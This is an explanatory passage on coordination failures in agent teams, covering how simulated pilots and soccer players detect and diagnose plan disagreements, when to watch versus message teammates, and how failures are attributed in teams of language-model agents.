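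For these two plans, much less monitoring would be enough. The links only need to connect the whole team, for example in a chain where each player watches the next, which takes ten links for eleven players. If some players are playing and others are standing still, at least one link must join the two groups, and the player watching along it sees a teammate acting against the watcher's own plan.

With more than two plans the argument is harder, because an agent on a third plan can hide the break between the two groups. Kaminka conjectures, without proof, that it is still enough for each key agent to watch, or be watched by, one other key agent for the same pair of plans. This condition would have held in over 70% of the game situations. The conjecture should also require that these links connect the whole team, as he evidently intends. Otherwise four key agents could form two separate pairs,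 each on a different plan, and nobody would notice the disagreement.

Reducing the number of teammates to watch also saves computation. Kaminka and Bowling timed RESL against their single-tree algorithm, YOYO. With 3,000 agents, RESL averaged 400 to 650 seconds of processor time per problem in three of the four test settings, while YOYO took less than half a second. In the fourth, a simplified soccer game with no ambiguity, RESL's time grew only in proportion to team size. However, YOYO cannot identify which agents disagree, and it still has to process an observation of every agent it watches.

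Kalech and Kaminka, in *Diagnosing a Team of Agents*, save effort in a similar way after a failure has been detected. They examine only one agent from each group whose members share a role and a path of plans, in simulated teams of up to 150 pilots.

None of these guarantees requires agents to see each other. Kaminka and Bowling note that a link can be a communication channel, and that the members may need to agree on a belief or a goal instead of a plan. The results would therefore also apply to software agents that read each other's messages, if each agent's messages are enough to distinguish the plans that the team might confuse.

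## Finding the cause and repairing the team

A pilot that notices a split knows that a teammate is on a different plan, but not how to respond. The attacker with the failed sensor should land if its teammate has seen the way-point, but fly on if the teammate has landed by mistake. To decide, it needs a diagnosis of which difference in beliefs put the two pilots on different plans.

Kalech (2007), in *Diagnosing Coordination Faults in Multi-Agent Systems*, gives two reasons why detection alone is not enough. The agent that caused the split may not be the one that noticed it, and a team that works around a split without finding its cause may run into it again. He grants that in a fast soccer game, just making a new plan can be better for a short while.

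### Reading beliefs off a plan

A plan's conditions link what a pilot is doing to what it believes. Kaminka and Tambe use two rules to ascribe beliefs to a teammate:

- If the teammate is still executing a plan, it does not believe that any of the plan's termination conditions holds, because otherwise it would have stopped.
- If the teammate has just started a plan, it believes the plan's selection conditions.

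The rule about termination conditions follows from how the pilots' programs work, but the rule about selection conditions is only a rule of thumb. A selection condition can stop being true after the plan has begun, so the watcher must recognise the new plan as soon as it starts.

Suppose that attacker A has the failed sensor and sees attacker B land. A is on F and, as far as it knows, none of F's termination conditions holds, so its relevant beliefs are as follows (¬ means "not"):

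$$B_A = \{\neg\text{WayPoint},\ \neg\text{Enemy},\ \neg\text{HaltOrder}\}$$

A infers that B has just switched to W, so B must believe W's selection condition and disbelieve its termination condition:

$$B_B = \{\text{WayPoint},\ \neg\text{ScoutMessage}\}$$

F and W are team plans, so the team should mutually believe the conditions for starting and ending them, and the two sets of beliefs should not contradict each other. The only contradiction is between WayPoint and ¬WayPoint, so the diagnosis is that B believes the team has reached the way-point and A believes it has not. The search is short because each set contains only the beliefs tied to a current plan.

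In 1998, Kaminka and Tambe reached the same answer with slightly different reasoning. B has ended F, so it must believe that at least one of F's termination conditions holds. It has also started W, so it must believe that the way-point has been reached. This is the only condition that both ends F and starts W. Kaminka and Tambe left open what to do when the two plans share no such condition. This could happen if A learned that B was already on J, because an attacker starts J when the scout calls, and the scout's call does not end F.

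The theory of teamwork can add to the diagnosis, because it allows a team to drop a plan only when the plan is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. In one example, the enemy shot down the scout but only some of the pilots knew. Those pilots began sending messages to arrange a replacement, which the others didn't understand and ignored. A pilot with the monitor infers that its teammates are replanning while it is still waiting under W. They would replan only if W had become impossible, and W becomes impossible only if the scout cannot finish its mission. The pilot therefore learns that the scout is lost without seeing the crash.

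### Why a wrong hypothesis spoils the diagnosis

A watcher can detect a split without knowing its teammate's new plan, but to diagnose the cause it has to pick the right plan, because the diagnosis uses that plan's conditions. For example, the scout on J saw both attackers on the ground, which fits both W and H. If the attackers were on W, they would believe that no message had come from the scout, which contradicts the scout's belief that it has called them. If they were on H, they would believe that headquarters had ordered a halt, which contradicts the scout's belief that it had not. The scout guessed H, so it found a contradiction that did not exist.

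Knowing the order of the plans can remove some of the ambiguity. An attacker in the air could be on either F or J, but it cannot go from F to J without waiting in between. If it was on F a moment ago and has not landed, it must still be on F. The order doesn't help tell W from H, because either can follow F.

### Whose belief to adopt

Even a correct diagnosis does not show which pilot is right. Engineers diagnose a faulty machine by comparing it with a model they know is correct, but Kalech and Kaminka point out that a team in disagreement has no such model.

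One option, which Kaminka and Tambe proposed in 1997, is for a watcher that believes it is at fault to adopt the beliefs it has inferred for its teammates. This works for attacker A, because once it believes the way-point has been reached, it switches to W and lands. But if B had missed the way-point instead, A would be giving up a correct belief. If both pilots believed they were at fault at the same time, they would swap plans and still disagree.

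Following the majority avoids the swap, but it fails when most of the sensors fail or when the watcher misreads the scout's plan.

Asking by radio settles what the teammate believes, which removes any error in the inferred plan. The reply doesn't show who is right unless it includes evidence, such as a position. The radio may also have failed, as it did for the attacker that never heard the scout's call.

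In 1998, Kaminka and Tambe avoided the problem by assuming that the pilots' perception was "incomplete, but not inconsistent". A sensor might fail to detect the way-point but would never report one that was not there. Under this assumption, a pilot that has detected the way-point is right, however many teammates have missed it. If a teammate believes something that the watcher does not know, the watcher adopts that belief, and if the watcher knows something that a teammate doesn't, it tells the teammate. Both pilots can apply this rule at once without swapping plans, because it leads them to the same belief.

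The table compares the rules for a team of three when the watcher has inferred everyone's plans correctly.

| Rule | Only the watcher missed the way-point | Only the watcher detected it | One teammate "detected" a way-point that isn't there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the differing belief | right | wrong | wrong |
| Follow the majority | right | wrong | right |
| Trust whoever detected it | right | right | wrong |

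The harm this assumption does depends on how often sensors report false detections. As a made-up example, suppose that each of three pilots independently misses the way-point on 10% of missions and reports a false one on 1%. If the team trusts any detection, it misses the way-point on 0.1% of missions and lands in the wrong place on about 3%. If it follows the majority, it misses the way-point on 2.8% and lands in the wrong place on 0.03%. The two rules go wrong about equally often at these rates, so trusting any detection is better only if false detections are rarer than this or do less harm than misses.

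The assumption covers sensors but not how agents infer each other's plans. If B lands because of engine trouble and A mistakes this for W, A will infer that B believes there is a way-point, adopt that belief and land too, although neither agent's sensor reported one. Kaminka and Tambe used the assumption only for repair, not for detection or diagnosis, and planned to remove it.

### Six ways to collect the beliefs

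Agents can avoid wrong guesses by telling each other their beliefs, but this takes messages. *On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2007) compares six methods that differ in who makes the diagnosis and how that agent learns what the others believe. Every agent can make the diagnosis, or only those that detected the disagreement, one agent named in advance, or the agent that expects to ask the fewest questions. The other agents either report all the beliefs tied to their current plans or wait for questions.

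An agent that asks questions first narrows down the possibilities:

1. It finds the plans that fit each teammate's behaviour, using RESL.
2. It works out which beliefs each of those plans would imply.
3. It asks about the belief whose answer should split the remaining possibilities most evenly, and repeats this until one is left.

For example, suppose attacker A has landed and sees the scout flying. Either the scout has not found the way-point and is on F, or it has found it and is on W. Asking whether the scout has found the way-point settles this. With four possibilities, it is better to ask about a fact that is true in two of them than one that is true in three, because either answer then leaves two possibilities, while the other question could leave three.

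Without exchanging messages, the agents can choose the one with the fewest questions to ask. Each agent works out what every teammate would need to ask, including about the agent itself. If they all see the same behaviour and run the same program, they will all pick the same agent, with a fixed numbering to break ties. If the attackers have landed and the scout has flown on, they pick the scout, which has nothing to ask because landing reveals the attackers' beliefs.

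Kalech and Kaminka ran each method on 33,000 simulated failures in teams of 2 to 36 helicopters. The table shows one failure, in which a scout and 19 attackers are flying to a way-point and only eight attackers detect the way-point. Failure notices are messages that tell the other agents about the split, and the time is the slowest agent's.

| Who diagnoses | How it learns beliefs | Belief messages | Failure notices | Time (ms) |
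|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent | reports | 912 | 380 | 2 |
| Those that detected the split | questions | 608 | 0 | 23 |
| One named in advance | reports | 46 | 380 | 2 |
| One named in advance | questions | 31 | 380 | 25 |
| The one with fewest questions | reports | 46 | 380 | 21 |
| The one with fewest questions | questions | 30 | 380 | 25 |

Using a single diagnosing agent cut the number of belief messages by at least 90%. Asking questions instead of collecting reports cut the remaining messages by about a third, but took about ten times as long to compute. In further tests, the time needed to infer beliefs grew exponentially with the number of beliefs per plan, while the number of messages grew only linearly. Kalech and Kaminka's earlier study of four of the methods, *On the Design of Social Diagnosis Algorithms for Multi-Agent Teams*, found the same pattern in teams of up to ten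 agents.

Sharing the work among all the agents removes the need for messages in detection but adds messages in diagnosis. In detection, what is ambiguous to one agent may be clear to another, so more watchers contribute more information without communicating. Diagnosis depends on beliefs that only their holders know for certain, so each extra diagnosing agent has to collect the same beliefs again. In the example, the 20 agents that detected the split each sent about 30 messages, although only one of them needed to.

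The saving in messages depends on whether one transmission can reach the whole team. Kalech and Kaminka counted a message to 19 teammates as 19 messages. If every helicopter could hear every transmission, the 912 reports would shrink to 48, hardly more than the 46 needed when a single agent does the diagnosis. Kalech and Kaminka also left failure notices out of their averages because they considered the effect negligible. In this example, the notices outnumber the belief messages of the method that sends the fewest by more than twelve to one, so the choice between reports and questions changes the total by only about 4%. A single transmission that everyone could hear would replace all the failure notices.

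Examining one agent per group further reduces the work in large teams. With two roles and four plans, a team of 150 helicopters has at most eight groups, so at most eight helicopters need to be examined. The method can fail if two members of a group ended the same plan for different reasons, which Kalech and Kaminka think is very rare. For coordination rules more general than agreement, Kalech proved that diagnosis is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In his experiments with robots, methods that used fewer resources generally gave less accurate diagnoses.

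All these methods diagnose only the beliefs that directly start or end a plan. They can find that attacker A does not believe the team has reached the way-point, but not that its sensor is broken. After A adopts its teammate's belief, the team agrees again, but A will probably miss the next way-point too.

### Finding the faulty step in a language-model team

Agents built on language models usually have no library of plans with written starting and ending conditions, so an observer cannot infer an agent's beliefs from its plan. Researchers have mostly tried to identify which agent made the mistake that caused a run to fail, and at which step. They call this automated failure attribution.

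The usual test of methods for finding the cause of a failure is Who&When, a benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it consists of 184 failed runs by two systems built on GPT-4o, and each run is labeled with its decisive mistake. A language model judge looks for that mistake by reading the whole transcript at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving the part it searches.

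Finding the step that caused a failure is harder than finding the agent responsible. An agent may speak many times in a run, so a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even leading models did very badly at finding the step in the first tests on Who&When. Those tests date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. A powerful judge is also expensive to run and can be unreliable on long transcripts (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026).

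Even a good score may show little about how well the judge reads. If the decisive mistake usually comes last, a program that always picks the last step will score well without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends subtracting the score of the best fixed rule (always first, always middle or always last) from the judge's score.

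Which step caused a failure also depends on how the cause is defined. Suppose a research agent reports a wrong figure at step 3, a checking agent overlooks it at step 8, and the team gives a wrong answer at step 10. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a step as decisive if correcting it would have saved the run. Step 3 meets this definition and step 8 perhaps does too, and the usual choice is the earliest. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which every continuation fails. Step 3 does not qualify, because the checker could still have caught the error. The two definitions therefore lead to different agents and suggest different repairs. *CoLFA* (2026) adds that a judge often cannot tell whether a step is wrong without the records of other agents, because the step's instructions and inputs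 came from them. It uses the records of work that agents hand to each other to decide which steps to examine together.

Some newer methods give the judge less to read or replace it. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a filter on normal steps and passes only unusual ones, with their surroundings, to the judge. Averaged over six judging methods on Who&When, this raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points for finding the agent at fault and 7.7 points for finding the step (about 14 more correct answers in 184 runs). *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) replaces the judge with a small model that generates no text. It beat the language-model judges at finding the step and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

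AgentRx, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* also describes, comes closest to the pilots' method. It has a language model write conditions that a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them and gives the judge the list of violations. These conditions partly serve the same purpose as those in the pilots' plans, but the model may write the wrong ones.

Other researchers try to identify the kind of failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a team was building a file-transfer tool. The reviewing agent asked for support for interrupted transfers, but the testing agent added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. Liu and colleagues had models sort 851 transcripts into 14 kinds of failure and averaged the F1 scores over the kinds, so that rare ones counted as much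 as common ones. From the transcript alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.372 and a smaller model scored 0.173. The smaller model scored 0.350 when the researchers also told it how the agents passed messages and which failures were common in that arrangement. Some of this gain may have come from knowing the failure rates rather than from reading the transcript better.

Nearly all these methods work on finished transcripts of runs known to have failed. They help a designer fix the system before the next run, whereas the pilots' diagnosis lets a team recover during the mission. To do the same, a program would have to identify the faulty step during the run, early enough for the team to redo it before other agents built on it. It would also have to recognise when nothing was wrong. Who&When contains only failed runs, so accuracy on it doesn't measure how often a program would blame an agent in a successful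 run.

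## Watching, asking, or relying on the shared surroundings

An attacker that has landed at the way-point has several ways to find out whether the scout knows the team has arrived. It can watch the scout, ask over the radio, wait for the scout to report, or listen to the messages the scout sends to others. It can also assume that the scout has seen the way-point, because both flew over the same ground.

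Grosz and Kraus distinguish passive monitoring, in which an agent waits for someone to notify it of a change, from active monitoring, in which it seeks out the change by watching or asking. Kaminka and Tambe note that researchers generally regard passive monitoring as using fewer resources but being less reliable. An agent that waits cannot tell whether a silent teammate has nothing to report or has sent a message that got lost.

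| Method | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a report | a message, which an enemy may detect | the message may get lost, and silence looks like agreement |
| Asking | two messages, and an interruption for the teammate | either message may get lost |
| Watching | computation, and keeping the teammate in sight | the same movements may fit several plans |
| Overhearing | attention to messages meant for others | teammates may change plans without sending a message |
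| Relying on shared surroundings | almost nothing | the teammate may not have seen the same thing |

### Watching or using the radio

In 1997, Kaminka and Tambe worked out when an agent should track a teammate and when it should communicate instead. The choice depends on the cost of tracking (TC), the cost of communicating (CC), which includes the cost to both sender and receiver, and the probability that each method gives correct information (PRT and PRC). It also depends on the cost of an error (ER), the value of learning something new (B), and the probability that the agent already knew it (PK).

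An agent that tracks always pays TC. It also pays ER if the tracking goes wrong, and gains B if it learns something new. Its average gain is therefore

$$(1-\text{PK})\,\text{B} - \text{TC} - (1-\text{PRT})\,\text{ER}$$

The gain from communicating is the same, with CC and PRC in place of TC and PRT. The term (1 − PK)·B appears in both, so it cancels when the agent compares them. Tracking is better when

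$$\text{TC} + (1-\text{PRT})\,\text{ER} < \text{CC} + (1-\text{PRC})\,\text{ER}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that TC is 1, PRT is 0.8, CC is 4, PRC is 0.95 and ER is 10. Tracking costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 on average, and communicating costs 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.5, so the agent should track. Communicating would lower the expected cost of errors by 1.5, but it costs 3 more before errors are counted. If ER were 20, both would cost 5 on average, and above that the agent should communicate.

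Kaminka and Tambe chose tracking for the helicopters because a radio message can expose the pilots to the enemy, whereas tracking mostly takes computation. They also judged that tracking is often reliable within a team and that messages quite often fail, but they gave no figures.

The value of the information cancels only because the calculation assumes that both methods are equally likely to reveal something new. That assumption fails when a teammate's behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose that attacker A is on W and scouts miss the way-point on 10% of missions. The scout flies ahead whether it is on F or W, so A can only assume that it is on W, and will be right 90% of the time. With a PRT of 0.9, watching costs 2 and the radio 4.5, so the rule selects watching. But watching can never reveal that the scout has missed the way-point, whereas asking would reveal it on nearly every mission where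 it had.

The calculation also counts B when the agent gets wrong information. If only correct information earned B, ER in the rule would become ER + (1 − PK)·B, and a higher B would favour the more reliable method. In the example, if B is 20 and the agent has a 50% chance of learning something new, the effective cost of an error doubles to 20 and the two methods tie.

### Whether to find out at all

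The 1997 rule only compares the two methods, but the agent could also do neither. Doing nothing costs nothing and gains nothing in this calculation, so tracking is worthwhile only if

$$(1-\text{PK})\,\text{B} > \text{TC} + (1-\text{PRT})\,\text{ER}$$

The value of the information cancelled out before, but it matters here. In the example, the right-hand side is 3, so if B is 20, tracking is worthwhile only when the chance of learning something new is above 15%. Communicating has a cost of 4.5, which raises the threshold to 22.5%. If teammates are on the expected plan 90% of the time, the information is worth only 2 on average, so the agent should neither track nor communicate.

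Newer systems can also do neither. In *Where Do You Mean?* (2026), cooperating robots compare physical actions, messages, questions and silence by their estimated benefit to the team minus their cost. A robot sends a message only if it expects the team to do better than if it stayed silent. It asks a question only if it expects the reply to help more than the best action it could take now.

How much an agent loses by sending a message depends on what it could otherwise be doing. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), each message takes time the agent could have spent acting, and it arrives one step late. *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026) measures time in seconds instead of counting each message as a full action, because a short message takes a robot less time than moving an object. The language-model agents in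 *Communication to Completion* (2025) choose a channel partly by its delay and by the effort needed to bring all participants together.

Even a message that takes few resources to send is wasted if the receiver already knows its content (PK = 1 in the 1997 rule). Similarly, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* that a lead agent gained little from having more than four others verify a program, because the extra agents learned little new about it. In *CooperBench* (2026), messages took up a meaningful share of the coding agents' actions.

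### Staying silent because everyone can see

Tambe had worked out a similar rule for the sender. When a STEAM agent learns that a team plan is finished, it has to decide whether to tell the others. Let τ be the probability that some teammates don't know, $C_{mt}$ the cost to the team if they carry on with the old plan, and $C_c$ the cost of the message. The team gains B for finishing the plan in either case. If the agent speaks and the message arrives, the team is left with B − $C_c$. If it stays silent, the team is left with B − τ$C_{mt}$ on average. The agent should therefore speak when

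$$\tau\, C_{mt} > C_c$$

When visibility is good, pilots following this rule announce enemy tanks but not way-points. Their teammates have probably seen both, but a pilot that hasn't seen a tank may be in serious danger, whereas little harm is done if one hasn't seen a way-point.

STEAM estimates τ by assuming that teammates in the same place have the same sensors and so see the same things. Because of this assumption, the pilots that detected the way-point did not announce it to the one that had missed it. STEAM can allow for conditions the pilots know about, and they began to announce way-points when visibility was poor, but it cannot allow for a fault that nobody has noticed.

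Tambe compared three versions of a four-helicopter team under six sets of conditions. One version announced everything, one used the rule, and one sent messages only when the stakes were high. The version that announced everything completed its mission but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the one using the rule. With more than six helicopters, the simulation of the version that announced everything could no longer run in real time.

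The near-silent version got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message the others needed. It got further when the whole team could hear the orders that headquarters had previously sent only to the commander. In a troop transport mission, a near-silent team managed with only one or two messages as long as events went as it expected, but it went wrong when Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late at the rendezvous.

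Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, analysed how much messages can add. Messages can help when each member sees only part of the world, but they add nothing when every member can see its complete state and all of them know this, because the team then reaches mutual belief without speaking.

Pynadath and Tambe also derived an exact test for whether an agent should announce that a goal has been reached. The agent compares the cost of the message with the expected loss if its teammates keep working on the finished goal. To calculate that loss, it must sum over every possible sequence of events and observations. With only 10 states of the world and 10 possible combinations of observations, looking five steps ahead involves 10 billion sequences. STEAM's rule needs only one multiplication and one comparison, but they found that agents using it tend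 to send too many messages in a significant range of settings. Tambe had treated an earlier case of such excess communication as an exception.

### Soccer players with and without messages

Kaminka and Tambe tested how far knowledge of the surroundings can replace messages in the simulated soccer games mentioned earlier. They used the 1997 and 1998 versions of their team. The 1998 players were better at tracking what was happening on the field. Both versions played the same opponent with messages switched on and with messages switched off. The 1997 team played about 15 games in each setting and the 1998 team played 30.

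Each group's score was its average time to agreement, meaning the average length of its plan changes over a game. A change begins when at least one member selects a new team plan and ends when the whole group agrees again, whether the others adopt the new plan or the member that changed returns to the old one. The score is 0 if the members always switch together and 6,000, the length of a game in time steps, if they disagree throughout. The program that calculated the score read the players' plans from recordings, so it did not have to infer them.

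| Group | Without messages | With messages | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 goalkeeping group | 32.80 | 5.79 | 27.01 |
| 1997 defenders | 57.5 | 6.81 | 50.69 |
| 1998 goalkeeping group | 13.28 | 3.65 | 9.63 |
| 1998 defenders | 12.99 | 3.98 | 9.01 |

Messages made agreement much faster in all four groups, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. The 1997 team depended on messages more. Without them, its goalkeeping group took about 27 time steps longer to agree, and the 1998 team's took about 10 longer.

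Because the measure is an average, a group with a hundred disagreements of six steps each gets the same score as a group with ten such disagreements. It also counts any agreement as success, so a group that quickly agrees on the wrong plan scores well.

Kaminka and Tambe therefore also looked at the results of the games. The 1997 team lost by an average of 3.38 goals with messages and 4.36 without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.032). The 1998 team lost by an average of 1.53 goals with messages and 2.13 without, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.13).

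Their explanation is that a team's knowledge of the field can partly replace its knowledge of its members. If every player can see for itself that play has stopped, they will all switch plans without needing to know anything about each other. Players that see less of the field have to learn about it from their teammates. Designers can therefore improve either the players' view of their surroundings or their knowledge of each other, and the better choice will depend on the task.

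Knowing more about the field only partly makes up for a lack of messages. The 1997 goalkeeping group with messages agreed faster than the 1998 group without them (5.79 steps against 13.28), although the 1998 players knew more about the field. Kaminka and Tambe varied only the messages within each team, not the players' view of the field, so other changes between 1997 and 1998 may explain some of the difference.

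They conclude that the designer of the 1998 team could drop messages relatively safely, but the scores support this only weakly. The 1998 team still did 0.60 goals worse without messages, compared with 0.98 for the 1997 team. The 1998 difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that messages made no difference.

### Listening in on a team

An agent can also learn from messages meant for others. The program OVERSEER followed the simulated evacuation this way because the alternatives were impractical. Four research groups had built the agents, which ran on computers in different parts of the United States, and changing each one to send reports would have been slow and disruptive. In some trial runs, the operators had to telephone each other to find out whether the system was working.

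Kaminka and colleagues estimated that 11 agents reporting at regular intervals, often enough to keep information about the team up to date, would have sent about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run. Reporting only the start and end of each plan would have taken about 2,000. The agents already exchanged about 100 messages as part of their work, and overhearing these required no additional messages.

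The drawback is that the messages provide little information. On average, the agents sent one message for every 20 changes of plan, counting each agent's changes separately. OVERSEER's accuracy averaged 84% and ranged from 72% to 97% across runs.

Kaminka and colleagues also tested how missing messages affects OVERSEER's accuracy. They hid a random 10% of the messages from it, although the agents still received them, and adjusted its predictions to allow for the loss. They did this three times for each of three runs. Accuracy fell by less than 8% in two runs and by slightly more than 10% in the third.

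They then gave transcripts of the same three runs to people. Five novices, who also had the team's plans and the average length of each plan, were correct about 60% of the time. One expert, Kaminka, did much better. OVERSEER beat Kaminka in two runs and did much worse in the third. Kaminka knew the system and those runs well, so this is a demanding comparison, but it involved only one expert and three runs.

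OVERSEER scales well because it uses a single plan tree for the whole team, as Kaminka and Bowling's YOYO does. A separate tree for each agent would require a link between every pair of agents that must agree, or 55 links per shared plan for a team of 11. The work would then grow at least as fast as the number of plans times the square of the number of agents. With a single tree, it normally grows with the number of plans plus the number of agents. For 40 plans, going from 10 agents to 100 would multiply the work by about 100 with separate trees and by less than 3 with a single tree. Kaminka and colleagues reported memory use for teams of 3 to 11 agents, so the savings for larger teams are inferred from this analysis.

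The single tree cannot represent two members of a group on different plans, which is a serious limitation when looking for coordination failures. Suppose OVERSEER had been monitoring the team's messages when the scout called the attackers forward and one of them missed the call. It would have inferred that both were on their way. Kaminka and colleagues say that additional checks can detect many such disagreements, but the program would need evidence of the split, such as a later message that contradicts the assumption of agreement.

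People also coordinate by overhearing. For *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods observed flight controllers for more than 130 hours, during four missions and 27 simulations. The controllers talk over shared audio channels, and each typically listens to at least four at a time while speaking on one. During one mission, the controller responsible for the mechanical systems announced a hydraulic leak. Many of the others immediately tuned in to the channel where that controller's team was discussing the details, so they could start working out how a shorter mission would affect their own systems before the flight director asked.

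Before contacting a colleague, a controller would also listen to the colleague's channel to judge how busy they were and decide when to ask. This reduces the interruption to the recipient, which the 1997 rule counts as a cost in CC.

Experienced listeners can also notice problems. Patterson and colleagues cite research on aircraft carriers, where seasoned crew members followed several conversations at once and reacted to almost anything that did not fit their expectations. Such listeners look for the disagreements that OVERSEER assumes do not occur. But every message on a shared channel takes attention from everyone listening, so Patterson and colleagues recommend keeping broadcasts for important announcements.

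## How well language-model agents track their teammates

A team of language-model agents usually consists of several instances of one model, or of a few different models, each with its own instructions and record of what it has seen. One may plan the work while another writes code and a third tests it. They learn about each other mainly from messages, from the files that teammates change, and from whatever parts of the team's log the designer shows them, so their position is closer to OVERSEER's than to the pilots'.

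A language-model agent's log is in some ways better evidence than a radar picture, because the agent can write that it is waiting for the scout, while a pilot has to infer this from a teammate's landing. The watcher still has to find out whether the agent is really waiting and whether both of them mean the same thing by "waiting".

### Plans without a library

A language-model agent gets a goal and a role instead of a plan library, and makes up most of its plan as it works. An agent monitoring it therefore can't assume, as the proofs about detection do, that the true plan is among the hypotheses it considers. The monitoring agent can use its own model to generate hypotheses. For example, Hypothetical Minds, a system described in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), writes and refines guesses about other agents' strategies in ordinary language, but nothing ensures that the right guess is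 among them.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists three more properties of these agents that break assumptions in older theories of coordination. First, their output is partly random, so the same agent in the same situation may act differently. The definition of a key agent relies on regular behavior, such as an attacker on plan W always landing. If an agent on any plan might occasionally take almost any action, every plan fits every agent, so the optimistic rule never reports a failure and the pessimistic rule always does.

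The watcher has to use probabilities. As an invented example, suppose an agent follows its plan 95% of the time and otherwise does what a rival plan requires. A watcher that starts 90% sure its teammate is on the shared plan will be 32% sure after one contrary action and 2% sure after two, if the slips are independent.

Second, messages are free text, so the item a receiver expects may be missing or take a different form. Third, the meaning of messages can drift over several rounds even though no single message is wrong. Two agents may both report that they are "finalising the report" while one is checking the figures and the other is rewriting the conclusions. Two pilots on W were on the same plan, but agents can share a label while following different plans, so a watcher that compares labels will miss the failure.

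*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that the watcher's picture of its teammates may also change from one interaction to the next, because the model processes the watcher's memories and observations afresh each time. RESL, by contrast, uses fixed rules to work out its hypotheses.

The same comparison applies to teams of language-model agents, whose members must agree on some things, such as the format of the data they pass to each other, and may differ on others. When the evidence fits both agreement and disagreement, a watcher still has to miss some failures, raise some false alarms, or ask the agents. Kaminka and Bowling's suggestion that any agent can become a key agent by announcing its plan also applies, provided the agent then follows that plan.

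### How many failures happen between agents

Language-model agents often don't track their teammates well. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 logged runs into 14 kinds. The runs came from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building agent teams, and mostly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Six of the kinds are failures between agents, and together they make up about 32% of all failures. The most common of the six, at 13.2% of all failures, is an agent reasoning its way to one step and then taking another.

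The 32% is close to the figure of over 30% that Kaminka and Tambe gave for coordination failures, but the two counts cover different things. The 32% includes cases where an agent contradicts its own reasoning, which may not involve a disagreement with a teammate. The other five kinds, which include withholding information, ignoring a teammate's input and failing to ask for clarification, make up about 19 of the 32 points. Some writers give much larger shares, such as the 79% of failures that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute to "specification and coordination issues", but that figure includes badly specified tasks and roles, which could also mislead an agent working alone.

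Because teammates' actions don't always match their stated plans, a watcher should treat a stated plan as a prediction and check it against what the teammate does, such as which files it changes and which tests it runs.

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, asked how many failures between agents come down to one agent misjudging what another knows or intends. They went through 242 runs that Cemri and colleagues' data marks as containing a failure between agents, and tried to turn each into a test question. A run qualified only if it met four conditions:

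1. A teammate had an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge.
2. Another agent acted without properly taking it into account.
3. The log showed what a better-coordinated action would have been.
4. Ishfaq and Melo could write a reasonably clear question and answer about it.

Only 39 of the 242 runs, or 16%, met all four. In one of these, an agent in charge of a Spotify account asked its supervisor for an access token. The supervisor should have supplied the token but was working with passwords instead. In another, a coder wrote the time of a scheduled job in a format that the scheduler does not accept, and the tester checked the time the job ran but not the format.

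Ishfaq and Melo had already set aside 258 more runs in which an assistant solved mathematics problems with a program that only executed its code and so had no beliefs to track. With these included, the share falls to about 8%. This figure may understate how often poor tracking causes failures, because runs also dropped out when their logs were too unclear to support a question. But it suggests that many failures between agents have simpler causes. Agents often repeated their prompts or looped through the same question and answer, and in one framework a built-in setting conflicted with the task.

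The share of runs that qualified varied widely by source. Among runs of MetaGPT, a framework that imitates a software company, 28 of 53 qualified when the agents used GPT-4o, 4 of 47 with Claude and none of 86 with CodeLlama. Ishfaq and Melo caution that the tasks also differed, so the rates can't be used to rank the models.

Training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the 39 questions did not change its answers to 28 new questions, two of which passed. The learning rate was too low to change the model's weights much, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would help. The scoring also counted overlapping words, so an answer could pass without being right about the teammate.

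### Two agents with half a puzzle each

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a team loses by having to share information. They took 32 kinds of puzzle that a single model can usually solve and split each into two partial views. In one maze task, for example, each agent sees about half of the grid, and the two must agree on a route. The agents exchange messages until one declares the answer final, with a limit of 50 exchanges. A program then scores the answer from 0 to 1.

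The collaboration tax is the score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the score of two copies of the same model with one partial view each. Sun and colleagues measured it for 11 models from seven providers, with 50 runs for each model and task, for a total of 17,600 paired runs. They also tested a single agent that received both partial views and had to merge them without a partner.

| Kind of task | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both views | Two agents, one view each | Share of solo score lost by the pair |
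|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (routes through mazes and maps) | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational (questions about graphs and family trees) | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint (timetables, seating plans, logic puzzles) | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

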